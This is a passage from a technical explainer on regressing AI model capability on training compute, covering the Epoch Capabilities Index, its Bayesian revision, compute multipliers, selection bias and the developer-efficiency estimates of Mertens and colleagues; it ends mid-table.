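| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | | 7% | 1% | 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | | 16% | 2% | 132 |
| GPT-5 mini (high effort) | | 87% | 20% | 144 |
| Grok 4 | | 84% | 12% | 146 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | | 87% | 25% | 150 |

When many of the largest models score close to a benchmark's ceiling, the fitted slope is too flat. In 2023, GPT-4 had nearly saturated GSM8K but could solve almost none of the mock AIME problems. By August 2025, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini had the same mock AIME score, although GPT-5 was six ECI points ahead. A regression using mock AIME scores would show no benefit from whatever extra compute went into GPT-5.

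Tests that are too hard cause the same problem for weak models. Llama 3-8B and GPT-4 both scored 1% on the mock AIME, although their ECI scores were about nine points apart. ECI therefore includes old benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU, which distinguish between weak models, along with harder tests for strong ones. Models evaluated on both make it possible to put the results on a common scale.

*A benchmark is a sensor* calculated how much precision is lost as a benchmark saturates. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, a score of 50% implied an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implied 176 ± 4. The curve is about five times flatter at 95% than at its midpoint, so the same error in the score produces an error in ECI about five times as large. The calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, though the post acknowledges that they vary less near 0% and 100%. With the noise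 formula that Epoch AI now uses, the uncertainty would grow from 0.75 at 50% to 1.7 at 95%.

The newest benchmarks have the opposite weakness. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the Rosetta Stone paper says its method probably overestimated how hard they were.

### The November 2026 revision

On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) kept the sigmoid equation but replaced the single best-fitting set of values with a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and steepness. A model's ECI is now the average of its distribution, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model's assumptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale.

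The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of actual scores around it is:

2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 points, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%. A noisy benchmark now has less influence on the result than a consistent one. A model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as the one for guessing, to receive an ECI.

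The scores changed little. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 shifted by about one point on average. The main gain is in comparing models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A researcher using an ordinary list of scores might treat both leads as equally certain.

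The probability distribution for scores can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 0.1% or 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticizes the influence of this choice. It could matter because 99.9% is 2.3 logits above 99%, which corresponds to 11 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. A model's other scores will limit the effect, but a researcher using ECI for the strongest models could test this by rerunning it with a different cutoff.

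Old ECI scores can also change when Epoch AI adds new results, because it estimates all the scores together. Anyone who publishes a regression on ECI should therefore record the date of the data.

### What one number leaves out

A single capability score can't represent the different strengths of developers' models. The Rosetta Stone paper shows these differences by comparing actual benchmark scores with those predicted from each model's overall capability. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper calls this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

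These residuals affect the residuals from the compute line, though the two are calculated separately. If a researcher measures capability by coding, Anthropic's models will tend to move up relative to the line and Google's will tend to move down. ECI evens this out only to the extent that its benchmarks are balanced. The fit determines how much each benchmark counts, but people decide which to include, and adding five more coding tests would shift the index toward coding. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a researcher can check whether a developer effect appears in each.

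*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, scores each model on four abilities instead of one. It starts from the observation that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the reverse. A single scale can't fit both patterns. The four axes that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work (long tasks done in steps), and older question-answering tests.

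This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did, but the data barely support it. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the average test-taker had about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The lab got the runs to agree more closely by specifying an order among groups of people and by assuming that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently.

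The assumption about new releases is a problem for a regression on compute because newer models in a family are usually trained with more compute, so part of any slope could come from the assumption instead of the scores. One-dimensional ECI avoids this problem, and Ruan and colleagues found that one dimension captures most of the variation. It is the better default for comparisons across many developers, as long as the researcher also checks individual domains.

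### Kimi K3 on two indices

The choice of measure can change a model's estimated lag by months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates how far Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026, trailed the best American models. It counts the months since the release of the frontier models just below and just above K3 in capability. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI.

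| Type of task | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic work | GDPval-AA (20%), Terminal-Bench (16%), τ³-Bench Banking (14%) | APEX-Agents, PostTrainBench |
| Scientific coding | SciCode (8%) | |
| Science and knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam (12%), AA-Omniscience (12%), GPQA (6%), CritPt (6%) | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA Verified |
| Long documents | AA-LCR (6%) | |
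| Mathematics | | AIME, FrontierMath |
| Chess | | Chess Puzzles |

Agentic work and coding made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong in these areas. It scored 57 overall, third behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On GDPval-AA, the component with the most weight, K3 had a rating of 1668, compared with 1600 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1494 for GPT-5.5.

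K3's factual knowledge had improved less evenly. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 46%, up from 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 51% compared with 39%. Accuracy had a weight of 8% in the overall score and avoiding hallucinations had 4%, so the two changes together added only about half a point to a total gain of 13 points.

The preliminary ECI emphasized areas where K3 was weaker more than the Artificial Analysis index did. K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, and the Artificial Analysis index had no dedicated mathematics test. Only two tests, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, appeared in both indices.

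K3's results therefore differ partly because of what each index contains. In scaling01's data, a score of 57 on the Artificial Analysis index usually goes with an ECI of about 158.3 across other models. K3's preliminary ECI was 155.5, or 2.8 points lower. The Rosetta Stone trend for the frontier is about 13 ECI points a year, and scaling01's figure for Anthropic, the fastest-improving American lab, is 18 even without its limited-release Mythos Preview model. At those rates, 2.8 points correspond to 1.9 to 2.6 months, or roughly half to two-thirds of the 3.8 months between the central estimates on the two indices. Much of the rest probably comes from how the American releases are spaced on each index, since a lag in months depends on which models have nearby scores.

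Chance could also explain the 2.8 points, because both estimates are uncertain. Scaling01's 90% interval for K3's preliminary ECI is 153.9 to 158.2, and the 80% interval for the conversion from the other index is 154.5 to 162.0. Scaling01 calculated the preliminary figure before Epoch AI had published a score for K3, using some results from Moonshot.

Scaling01 prefers ECI because nobody sets its weights by hand. That is a good reason to use it to measure general capability, but the Artificial Analysis index may be more relevant to someone who wants to know how well Chinese models perform office work. With the same training compute, K3 would probably look more efficient in a regression that uses the Artificial Analysis index than in one that uses ECI.

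## Fitting the line and converting residuals into compute

A researcher can fit the line once each model has a compute estimate and a capability score. Several fitting methods exist, and they give different slopes because they compare different sets of models. In the equations below, Y is a model's capability (a logit, an ECI score or another measure), x is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, and s is the slope.

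### One line for all models

The simplest regression fits a single line to every model:

Y = a + s × x + residual

This slope measures how capability differs between models trained with different amounts of compute. It is useful for predicting a model's score from its compute alone. It is a poor estimate of how much a lab would gain from more compute, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and may come from better labs, and the slope includes those advantages.

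### A line for each model family

A researcher can avoid most of this problem by fitting a separate line to each family, f:

Y = a_f + s_f × x + residual

A developer usually trains the models in a family with the same methods and similar data, and releases them at about the same time. A slope fitted within a family therefore comes closer to the effect of compute alone.

Ruan and colleagues treated a_f and s_f together as a family's efficiency at turning compute into capability. They also found a way to express capability in units of compute. For each model, they calculated how much compute a reference family, Llama 2, would have needed to match it:

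log₁₀(equivalent compute) = (Y − a_ref) / s_ref

Alder Small, for example, matches Birch Large with a tenth of the compute, so its Birch-equivalent compute is ten times its actual compute. That ratio is its compute multiplier relative to Birch.

Most families, however, contain only three to five models. A line through four points can fit well and still have an uncertain slope. With an R² of 0.9, the 95% interval for the slope would run from just below zero to about twice the estimate. Kearns adds that the main capability dimension in this kind of analysis tends to be a proxy for model size, in which case some of the close fit between capability and compute is built in.

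In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) criticize Ruan and colleagues for using a separate coefficient for each combination of family and benchmark, which they say leads to a poor fit and weak predictions. They give all families a common slope and treat each family's efficiency as a random draw from a normal distribution. They compare this to stochastic frontier analysis, which economists use to estimate how efficiently firms turn inputs into outputs.

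When families share a slope, data from the others help fit the line for a family with two models. But this requires the extra assumption that a family's efficiency is unrelated to its compute. The statistical guarantees that Cai and colleagues prove also require many families, so adding more models to the same few families isn't enough.

### Developer and period effects

Mertens and colleagues used one slope for all models but let the line move up or down for each developer, j, and release period, t:

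Y = a + s × x + d_j + p_t + residual

The term d_j is the developer effect, and p_t is the progress that all developers shared. The slope comes mainly from comparing models by the same developer in the same period. The residual is the difference between a model's capability and the capability fitted from its compute, developer and period.

This equation is the most direct way to compare developers, but it assumes that all the lines are parallel. It also depends on the choice of periods. Mertens and colleagues used three periods of nine to twelve months each, so a developer that released most of its models late in a period could look better than it was. They repeated the analysis with quarterly periods and with a smooth time trend, and the developer effects changed little.

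### A curve near the top of the scores

The first three methods describe average performance. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimated what a developer could attain with a given amount of compute. They fitted a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute:

98th percentile of score = y₀ + L × σ(a + s × x)

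Here σ is the sigmoid, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The fitted curve minimizes an uneven penalty called pinball loss. Each point a model scores above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss, while each point below adds only 0.02. The total is lowest when about 2% of models lie above the curve, so the curve estimates the 98th percentile of scores. Unlike the highest score, the 98th percentile doesn't tend to rise just because the sample contains more models.

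The data included about 5,000 existing results for open-weight models and the team's own tests of 2,400 models. Most of the models were fine-tuned versions of other models, and x includes only the base model's pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves reached 54% on MATH Level 5, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on GPQA.

Zhang and colleagues split the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against those from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the old curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on an instruction-following test, too many new models scored above the curve. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the coverage error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

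The newly tested models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, gave similar results. The best of them still fell below the old curves on most benchmarks, but not on MATH Level 5, where the improvement came mainly at high levels of compute. The effect of model size also varied by subject. By the end of the period, the estimated 98th percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters was 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, which tests more factual knowledge.

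Leaked test questions could have inflated the mathematics scores, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition did better on its problems than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. Across 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant.

A developer could shape this curve with one excellent model even if the rest of its models were poor, so the curve doesn't measure a typical developer effect. It is more useful for judging whether a lab with limited compute could reach a given score at all. Zhang and colleagues estimated nearly the same curve from a well-chosen subset of models, using about 20% of the full testing budget.

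### From an effect to a compute multiplier

Suppose a developer effect raises capability by d. The compute multiplier, M, is the factor by which a baseline developer would have to increase its compute, C, to get the same gain:

a + s × log₁₀(M × C) = a + s × log₁₀(C) + d

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so most of the terms cancel. This leaves s × log₁₀(M) = d, or:

M = 10^(d/s)

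The same formula converts period effects and the residuals of individual models. The effect and the slope must be on the same scale, so an effect in logits needs a slope in logits.

Some researchers use natural logarithms instead. The slope, k, is then the gain from multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7, and the formula becomes M = e^(d/k). Multiplying k by 2.303 gives the slope per tenfold increase.

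Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone paper estimates how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, it finds an average slope of 0.168 for capability against the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models at each date, capability at equal compute rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year (mistakenly using 10 instead of e would give 59).

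The paper also reports several other estimates:

| Models used to estimate the slope | Slope (k) | Yearly gain at equal compute | Yearly reduction in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× |
| All models, without release dates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) |
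| All models, with release dates | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× (7–40) |

The paper doesn't state the last slope, but the other two figures in the row imply it. On the public ECI scale, the average slope is about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the yearly gain is about 7 points.

### Small errors in the slope

The slopes for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 differ by a factor of 1.7, but the resulting estimates of progress differ by a factor of five. One reason is that the slope is in the exponent. If the slope is half its true value, the multiplier is squared. The larger the multiplier, the more an error matters:

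| True multiplier | If the slope is 25% too low | If the slope is 25% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 22 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 235 | 26 |

Estimates of progress have a second problem, because the slope also affects the yearly gain. The gain at equal compute is what remains of the total growth in capability after subtracting the part due to extra compute:

yearly gain = total growth − k × growth in ln(compute)

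A lower slope means subtracting less, which raises the gain, and it also lowers the number the gain is divided by. The three Llama rows are consistent with total growth of about 0.61 units a year and compute growing nearly sixfold a year. With those figures, lowering the slope k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the gain from 0.26 to 0.40.

Rounding affects the result. The rounded figures for Llama 3.1 give e^(0.40/0.12), or 28, but the paper reports 20. If the slope before rounding was 0.124, the result would be about 25.

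The estimate also depends on how progress is defined. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, looks only at models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. With the author's preferred weighting of scores, the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. This describes how fast the most efficient developers catch up with old capabilities, which can be faster than typical progress. Selecting only record-setting models also favors those with underestimated compute.

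Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that almost all the evidence points to rapid improvement, but that the estimates rely on "dubious statistical assumptions". Relaxing some of these assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

### Compute and release dates rise together

Developers have used more compute over time while also improving their methods, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two on capability. No regression could separate them if every lab used exactly ten times as much compute each year and scores rose by 24 points a year. A slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, with 12 points of yearly progress from better methods, would fit perfectly, and so would a slope of 18 with 6 points of progress. The first fit would mean that the compute needed for a given score fell tenfold each year, and the second that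 it fell only 2.2-fold.

Real data are less extreme because labs release small models as well as large ones. Still, a regression that leaves out the date will overestimate the slope:

slope without dates = true slope + yearly gain × years later per tenfold increase in compute

In Epoch AI's figures, for example, the slope per tenfold increase in compute is 0.51 units across all models when the regression omits release dates, and 0.39 within model families. If the within-family slope is right, the difference would be explained if models with ten times the compute came out about five months later on average.

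Including the date removes this bias but also some of the real variation in compute, so errors in the compute estimates flatten the slope more (see attenuation). This may partly explain why the slope with the date included, about 0.12, is lower than the family average of 0.168. The family average is the most defensible of the three slopes, although it is based on only 12 models.

### Better labs may use more compute

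Compute may also be related to the quality of labs' methods when comparing labs at a single date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, for instance in small experiments. Labs with good methods may attract more compute or find it more worthwhile to use, but a lab with much better methods could lead without a huge training run and so might use less.

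The four imaginary models show how much this can matter. If Alder, the better lab, trains only its large model and Birch trains only its small one, the line runs from 30% at 10²⁴ FLOP to 54% at 10²⁵. Its slope is 24 points, twice the true value. Both models lie exactly on the line, so their residuals are zero and Alder's advantage disappears. If Alder instead trains only its small model and Birch only its large one, both score 42%, so the slope is zero and compute appears to have no effect.

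Whitfill proves the general result for a regression of loss on dataset size and date. The regression will usually underestimate algorithmic progress if labs with better methods use more data, and overestimate it if they use less. In a simulation with real dates and dataset sizes, true progress was 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the labs' methods vary, which Whitfill had to assume.

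Some evidence suggests that the bias is large. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent on dataset size of about 0.37, but a 2024 study of published models by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, the 2024 study would have overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the studies differ in other ways. Ho and colleagues attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

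Developer effects, which give each lab a separate term in the regression, solve part of the problem. If Alder's methods are always better than Birch's, these terms account for the difference, provided each lab has models at more than one level of compute. They don't help if a lab tries several methods and then spends the most compute on the one that works best, because the difference is then between models from the same lab.

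Whitfill suggests two better solutions. One is to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. The other is to find what economists call an instrument, something that changes labs' compute without affecting their methods. Export controls may not qualify, even though governments imposed them for political reasons, because a shortage of chips may also push labs to develop more efficient methods.

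### Unreleased models

Labs can train models they never release, and whether they release a model may depend on how well it performs. These missing models can flatten the slope, as shown in the section on training compute. They can also create the appearance of progress when the standard for release rises over time.

Suppose models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score 36% on average and those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP score 48%, with a standard deviation of 6 points at each level. If labs release only models that score at least 36%, the released models average 40.8% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 48.3% at 10²⁵ FLOP.

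If labs later raise the standard to 42%, the average released score rises by another 4.4 points for small models and 1.4 for large ones. A regression with period effects would count this as shared progress, even though no lab's methods had improved. Similarly, a lab that releases only its best models will look more efficient than one that releases everything.

### When better algorithms change the slope

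The multiplier formula assumes that a better method raises capability by the same amount at every level of compute. Some methods may instead raise capability more at higher levels of compute, which makes the line steeper. The multiplier then depends on the level of compute at which the researcher measures it.

Suppose an old method gains 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a new one gains 15, and the two score equally at 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the new method is 6 points ahead, so it could match the old method's score with 10^(6/15), or 2.5, times less compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it is 12 points ahead and could match the old method's score with 6.3 times less compute. A lab with little compute would therefore gain much less from adopting the new method than a lab with a lot.

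In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and with an older design called an LSTM. Both had between about 1.6 million and 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted lines to the compute levels of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early form of Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

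That last figure extrapolates far beyond the compute they tested, and better tuning might have helped the LSTM. But the change in slope within the experiments is evidence against using a single multiplier for every method. Most improvements may not work this way, since the slope hardly changed when Gundlach and colleagues removed several later refinements from the Transformer.

Changing slopes also make the rate of progress depend on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with the same method but more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant, roughly twofold advantage.

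To check for such a change, Mertens and colleagues allowed a different slope in each period. The slope was 25% steeper in the last period than in the first, but the standard error was larger than this difference, so the data are consistent with no change or a substantial one. In Zhang and colleagues' results on MATH Level 5, the curve rose mainly at high compute, which fits a change in slope better than a parallel shift.

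A researcher who finds different slopes should report the multiplier at a stated level of compute and name the reference developer or method.

### Checks to ask for

A reader can ask for the results with each developer left out in turn. If one lab's models largely determine the slope, errors in that lab's compute figures will affect every other lab's multiplier. The sixfold estimate from the Epoch AI paper can't pass this test, because all three families behind its main slope come from Meta. Leaving out only Llama 3.1, whose slope the paper describes as suspect, would raise the average slope to 0.19 and reduce yearly progress to between fourfold and fivefold. Including distilled models added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which gave a slope of 0.15 and progress of about eightfold a year.

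Another useful check is to fit the regression to earlier models and predict later ones. This is stricter than holding out models at random, which can put fine-tuned versions of the same base model on both sides of the split. Zhang and colleagues did this for their curve. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2-7B and tested them on 30 larger ones. They also published predictions and later checked them against 20 new models. Their predictions were accurate, but they used other benchmark scores as inputs. Predictions from training compute alone were considerably worse, so the accurate predictions don't validate a regression on compute.

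The standard errors should allow for correlation between models from the same developer, and researchers usually cluster them by developer to do this. Models from the same developer share staff, data and often a base model, so ten of them contain less information than ten from different developers. If there are 100 models from ten developers and the correlation within each developer is 0.5, their average is about as precise as the average of 18 independent models.

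Clustered standard errors work well only with many developers, and tend to be too small with about ten. The wild cluster bootstrap is often more reliable. It repeatedly refits the regression after randomly flipping the signs of each developer's residuals.

Clustering has a more basic flaw for developer effects. Once a developer has its own term in the regression, its residuals must add up to zero, so the formula leaves out most of the uncertainty from having only a few of its models. This may be why Mertens and colleagues report a standard error of just 0.07 logits for Nvidia, the smallest for any developer in their main regression.

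Finally, the multiplier needs its own interval that includes the uncertainty in the slope. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress between their first and last periods was worth 0.69 logits (standard error 0.13), and that the slope is 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute (standard error 0.19). These estimates give a multiplier of 7.5. If the slope were known exactly, the 95% interval would be 3.6 to 16.

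Fieller's method, a standard way to find an interval for a ratio, allows for errors in both the effect and the slope. The interval contains every ratio r for which the effect minus r times the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the two errors are independent, the interval becomes 3 to 61.

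## How much developers differ at equal compute

Mertens and colleagues estimated separate effects for ten major developers. Their two main findings are that efficiency varies 61-fold and that compute accounts for 80–90% of frontier performance. However, the ranking of developers changes between small and large models, and the percentage depends on an arbitrary starting point for measuring compute.

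### The 809 models

Most of the scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran the same tests on thousands of them. Mertens and colleagues added scores for 87 models, including closed ones, from TIGER Lab, which created the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Developers reported some of those scores themselves. For 16 models, the researchers took figures for size and training data from LifeArchitect.ai. The sample runs from October 2022 to March 2025 and excludes reasoning models.

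The measure of capability is the MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing and converted to a logit. All MMLU-Pro scores below are corrected. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that GPQA is harder than MMLU-Pro after this correction, although raw scores made MMLU-Pro look like one of the leaderboard's two hardest tests.

The ten major developers account for only 122 of the 809 models. Mertens and colleagues sorted the other developers into three groups by the average compute of their models, and compared each major developer with the lowest-compute group. To have its effect estimated separately, a developer needed more than three models and at least one score above 30%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI qualified under a separate criterion because they had released well-known, strong models. Choosing developers partly by their success makes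 it less surprising that all ten came out ahead of the lowest-compute group. Adding IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the list gave similar results.

The data measure progress over time imperfectly. Hugging Face began testing models on MMLU-Pro only in June 2024, so an older model entered the data only if someone still thought it worth testing. The early models that were tested were probably better than average, which would make later progress look too small. The leaderboard also dates each model by its upload, so if someone fine-tuned a 2023 model and uploaded the result in 2025, the regression treats it as a 2025 model.

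### How much of the variation compute explains

The regression explains 53% of the variation in logit scores across the full sample. Mertens and colleagues attribute 32% to compute, 14% to the developer and the remaining 7% or so to the release period. Among the 122 models from the major developers, compute explains 45%, while developer and release period together explain about 19%.

These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which divides credit among overlapping variables. Developers that use more compute may also have better methods, so whichever variable enters the regression first gets credit for both. The decomposition adds compute, developer and period in all six possible orders, records how much each one improves the fit, and averages the results.

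The shares depend on which models are in the sample. Among Alder's and Birch's four imaginary models, compute and the lab each explain half of the variation. If the two labs had trained their large models with 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁵, and the scores had followed the same slope, Alder would still lead by 12 points at equal compute, but compute would explain 80% of the variation and the lab only 20%. The 32% therefore describes a sample in which compute varies enormously, and it doesn't show how much a particular lab would gain from more compute.

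The slope is more useful for that. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 logits, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

### Ten developers compared

The table converts the developer effects into compute multipliers. The intervals ignore uncertainty in the slope. The last column comes from a separate regression on the 61 major-developer models with the most compute, which compares each developer with DeepSeek.

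| Developer | Effect in logits (standard error) | Multiplier over small developers | 95% interval | Multiplier over DeepSeek, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 | 41–92 | about 1/160,000 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60 | 37–99 | 1.3 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 | 9–57 | 0.6 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 | 0.2–950 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 | 0.2–550 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 8.7 | 0.2–380 | 2.4 |
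| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7.0 | 2.3–22 | 0.2 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6.2 | 2.0–19 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 4.8 | 1.0–23 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 | 0.6–8 | 1 |

The efficiency estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very imprecise. OpenAI's models could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient as those of small developers to 550 times as efficient.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because most of the uncertainty seems to come from the slope. OpenAI uses far more compute than small developers, so the regression must extrapolate far to estimate what a small developer would have scored with OpenAI's compute. If the gap were 3.6 orders of magnitude, the slope's standard error of 0.192 would become 0.69, which is OpenAI's standard error. If OpenAI's standard error does come from the slope, a slope one standard error lower would raise OpenAI's multiplier from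 10 to about 320, and a slope one standard error higher would cut it to 1.3.

Another problem is that the compute figures for these three companies rely on model sizes that Thompson inferred partly from benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. Thompson puts GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters, but a method from Pine AI that infers size from a model's factual knowledge gives about 720 billion. With the larger figure, GPT-4o would look 3.6 times less efficient.

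Microsoft and Nvidia have much narrower intervals, but these are based on standard errors that leave out most of the uncertainty from having only a few models per developer.

### Differences within a developer

Models from the same developer also vary widely. After accounting for compute, developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a major-developer model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. The difference is about 1.3 logits, or roughly the gap between scoring 65% and 35%. This gap is wider than the one between Microsoft and DeepSeek, so a developer's average is a poor guide to any one of its models.

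Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, fine-tuning and specialization could explain the variation. They treat the remaining variation as a sign that developers could still become much more efficient. But some of it must be measurement error, such as the probable 18-fold overcount of DeepSeek-V3's compute.

Logits can also exaggerate differences between weak models. Scores of 1% and 2% are 0.70 logits apart, which at the study's slope corresponds to an almost eightfold difference in compute. That is more than the shared progress the researchers found over the whole period. A developer that released a few very small models could therefore show a wide spread in efficiency because their scores differed by a single percentage point.

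### Large models and small ones

Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression for the major developers alone, then split those developers' models at the median level of compute. The table shows how the main results change.

| Sample | Models | Slope (logits per tenfold increase) | Shared progress, first to last period | Microsoft's multiplier over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× | 27 |
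| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× | 18 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× | 20 |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 51× | 1.3 |

In the full sample, Microsoft seems able to match DeepSeek with 1/27 of the compute. That advantage almost disappears among large models, so the figure doesn't apply to the strongest models.

The estimate of shared progress is just as unstable. The study's headline figure is 7.5-fold, but the estimate is 1.7-fold for the major developers' smaller models and 51-fold for their larger ones. Neither the 1.7-fold nor the 2.2-fold estimate is statistically distinguishable from no progress. Even in the full sample, all the estimated progress came between the first period and the second. The effect was 0.70 logits in the period ending in June 2024 and 0.69 in the one ending in March 2025. Methods probably didn't stop improving in mid-2024,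 so the lack of further progress may reflect old base models that people fine-tuned and uploaded later.

Nvidia has the strangest result, as the most efficient developer in the full sample but by far the least efficient among large models. For a model trained with 10^24.5 FLOP in the last period, the large-model regression predicts a score of 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Google. The large-model group has 61 models, so one or two Nvidia models scoring close to guessing could produce this result. The published coefficients for smaller models also seem to contain a misprint. They put Qwen 1.43 logits above Nvidia, although every other developer is below Nvidia. A minus sign is probably missing, because Qwen would otherwise be ahead of Nvidia in both halves of the sample but behind it in the full sample.

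Mertens and colleagues say that "secret sauce", their name for a developer's own techniques, matters mostly for smaller models. The coefficients support this when the gap between developers is measured in logits, but not when it is measured in compute. Leaving out Nvidia and Qwen's doubtful figure, the widest gap is 1.7 logits among smaller models and 0.8 among larger ones. In compute, the gap is 37-fold among smaller models (Microsoft over Meta) and 52-fold among larger ones (xAI over Meta), because the slope is lower for larger models and each logit therefore takes more compute to gain.

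The 52-fold gap relies on outside guesses about xAI's compute. Microsoft's lead over Meta doesn't depend on those guesses, and it falls from 37-fold among smaller models to about 10-fold among larger ones. In the researchers' direct test, developers with larger models had lower multipliers on average, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

### Where the 80–90% comes from

The claim about the frontier is based on two models. Llama 2-70B had the highest score in the first period, 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 had the highest in the last, 84.6%. For each model, Mertens and colleagues added up the contributions of compute, period, developer and the model's own residual, then calculated compute's share of the total. That share was 77% for Llama 2-70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

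A share of this kind depends on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, because the regression uses the logarithm of compute, which has no natural zero. Both percentages imply a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table shows them recalculated for other starting points, with the same coefficients and scores.

| Compute counted from | Compute's share, Llama 2-70B | Compute's share, GPT-4.5 |
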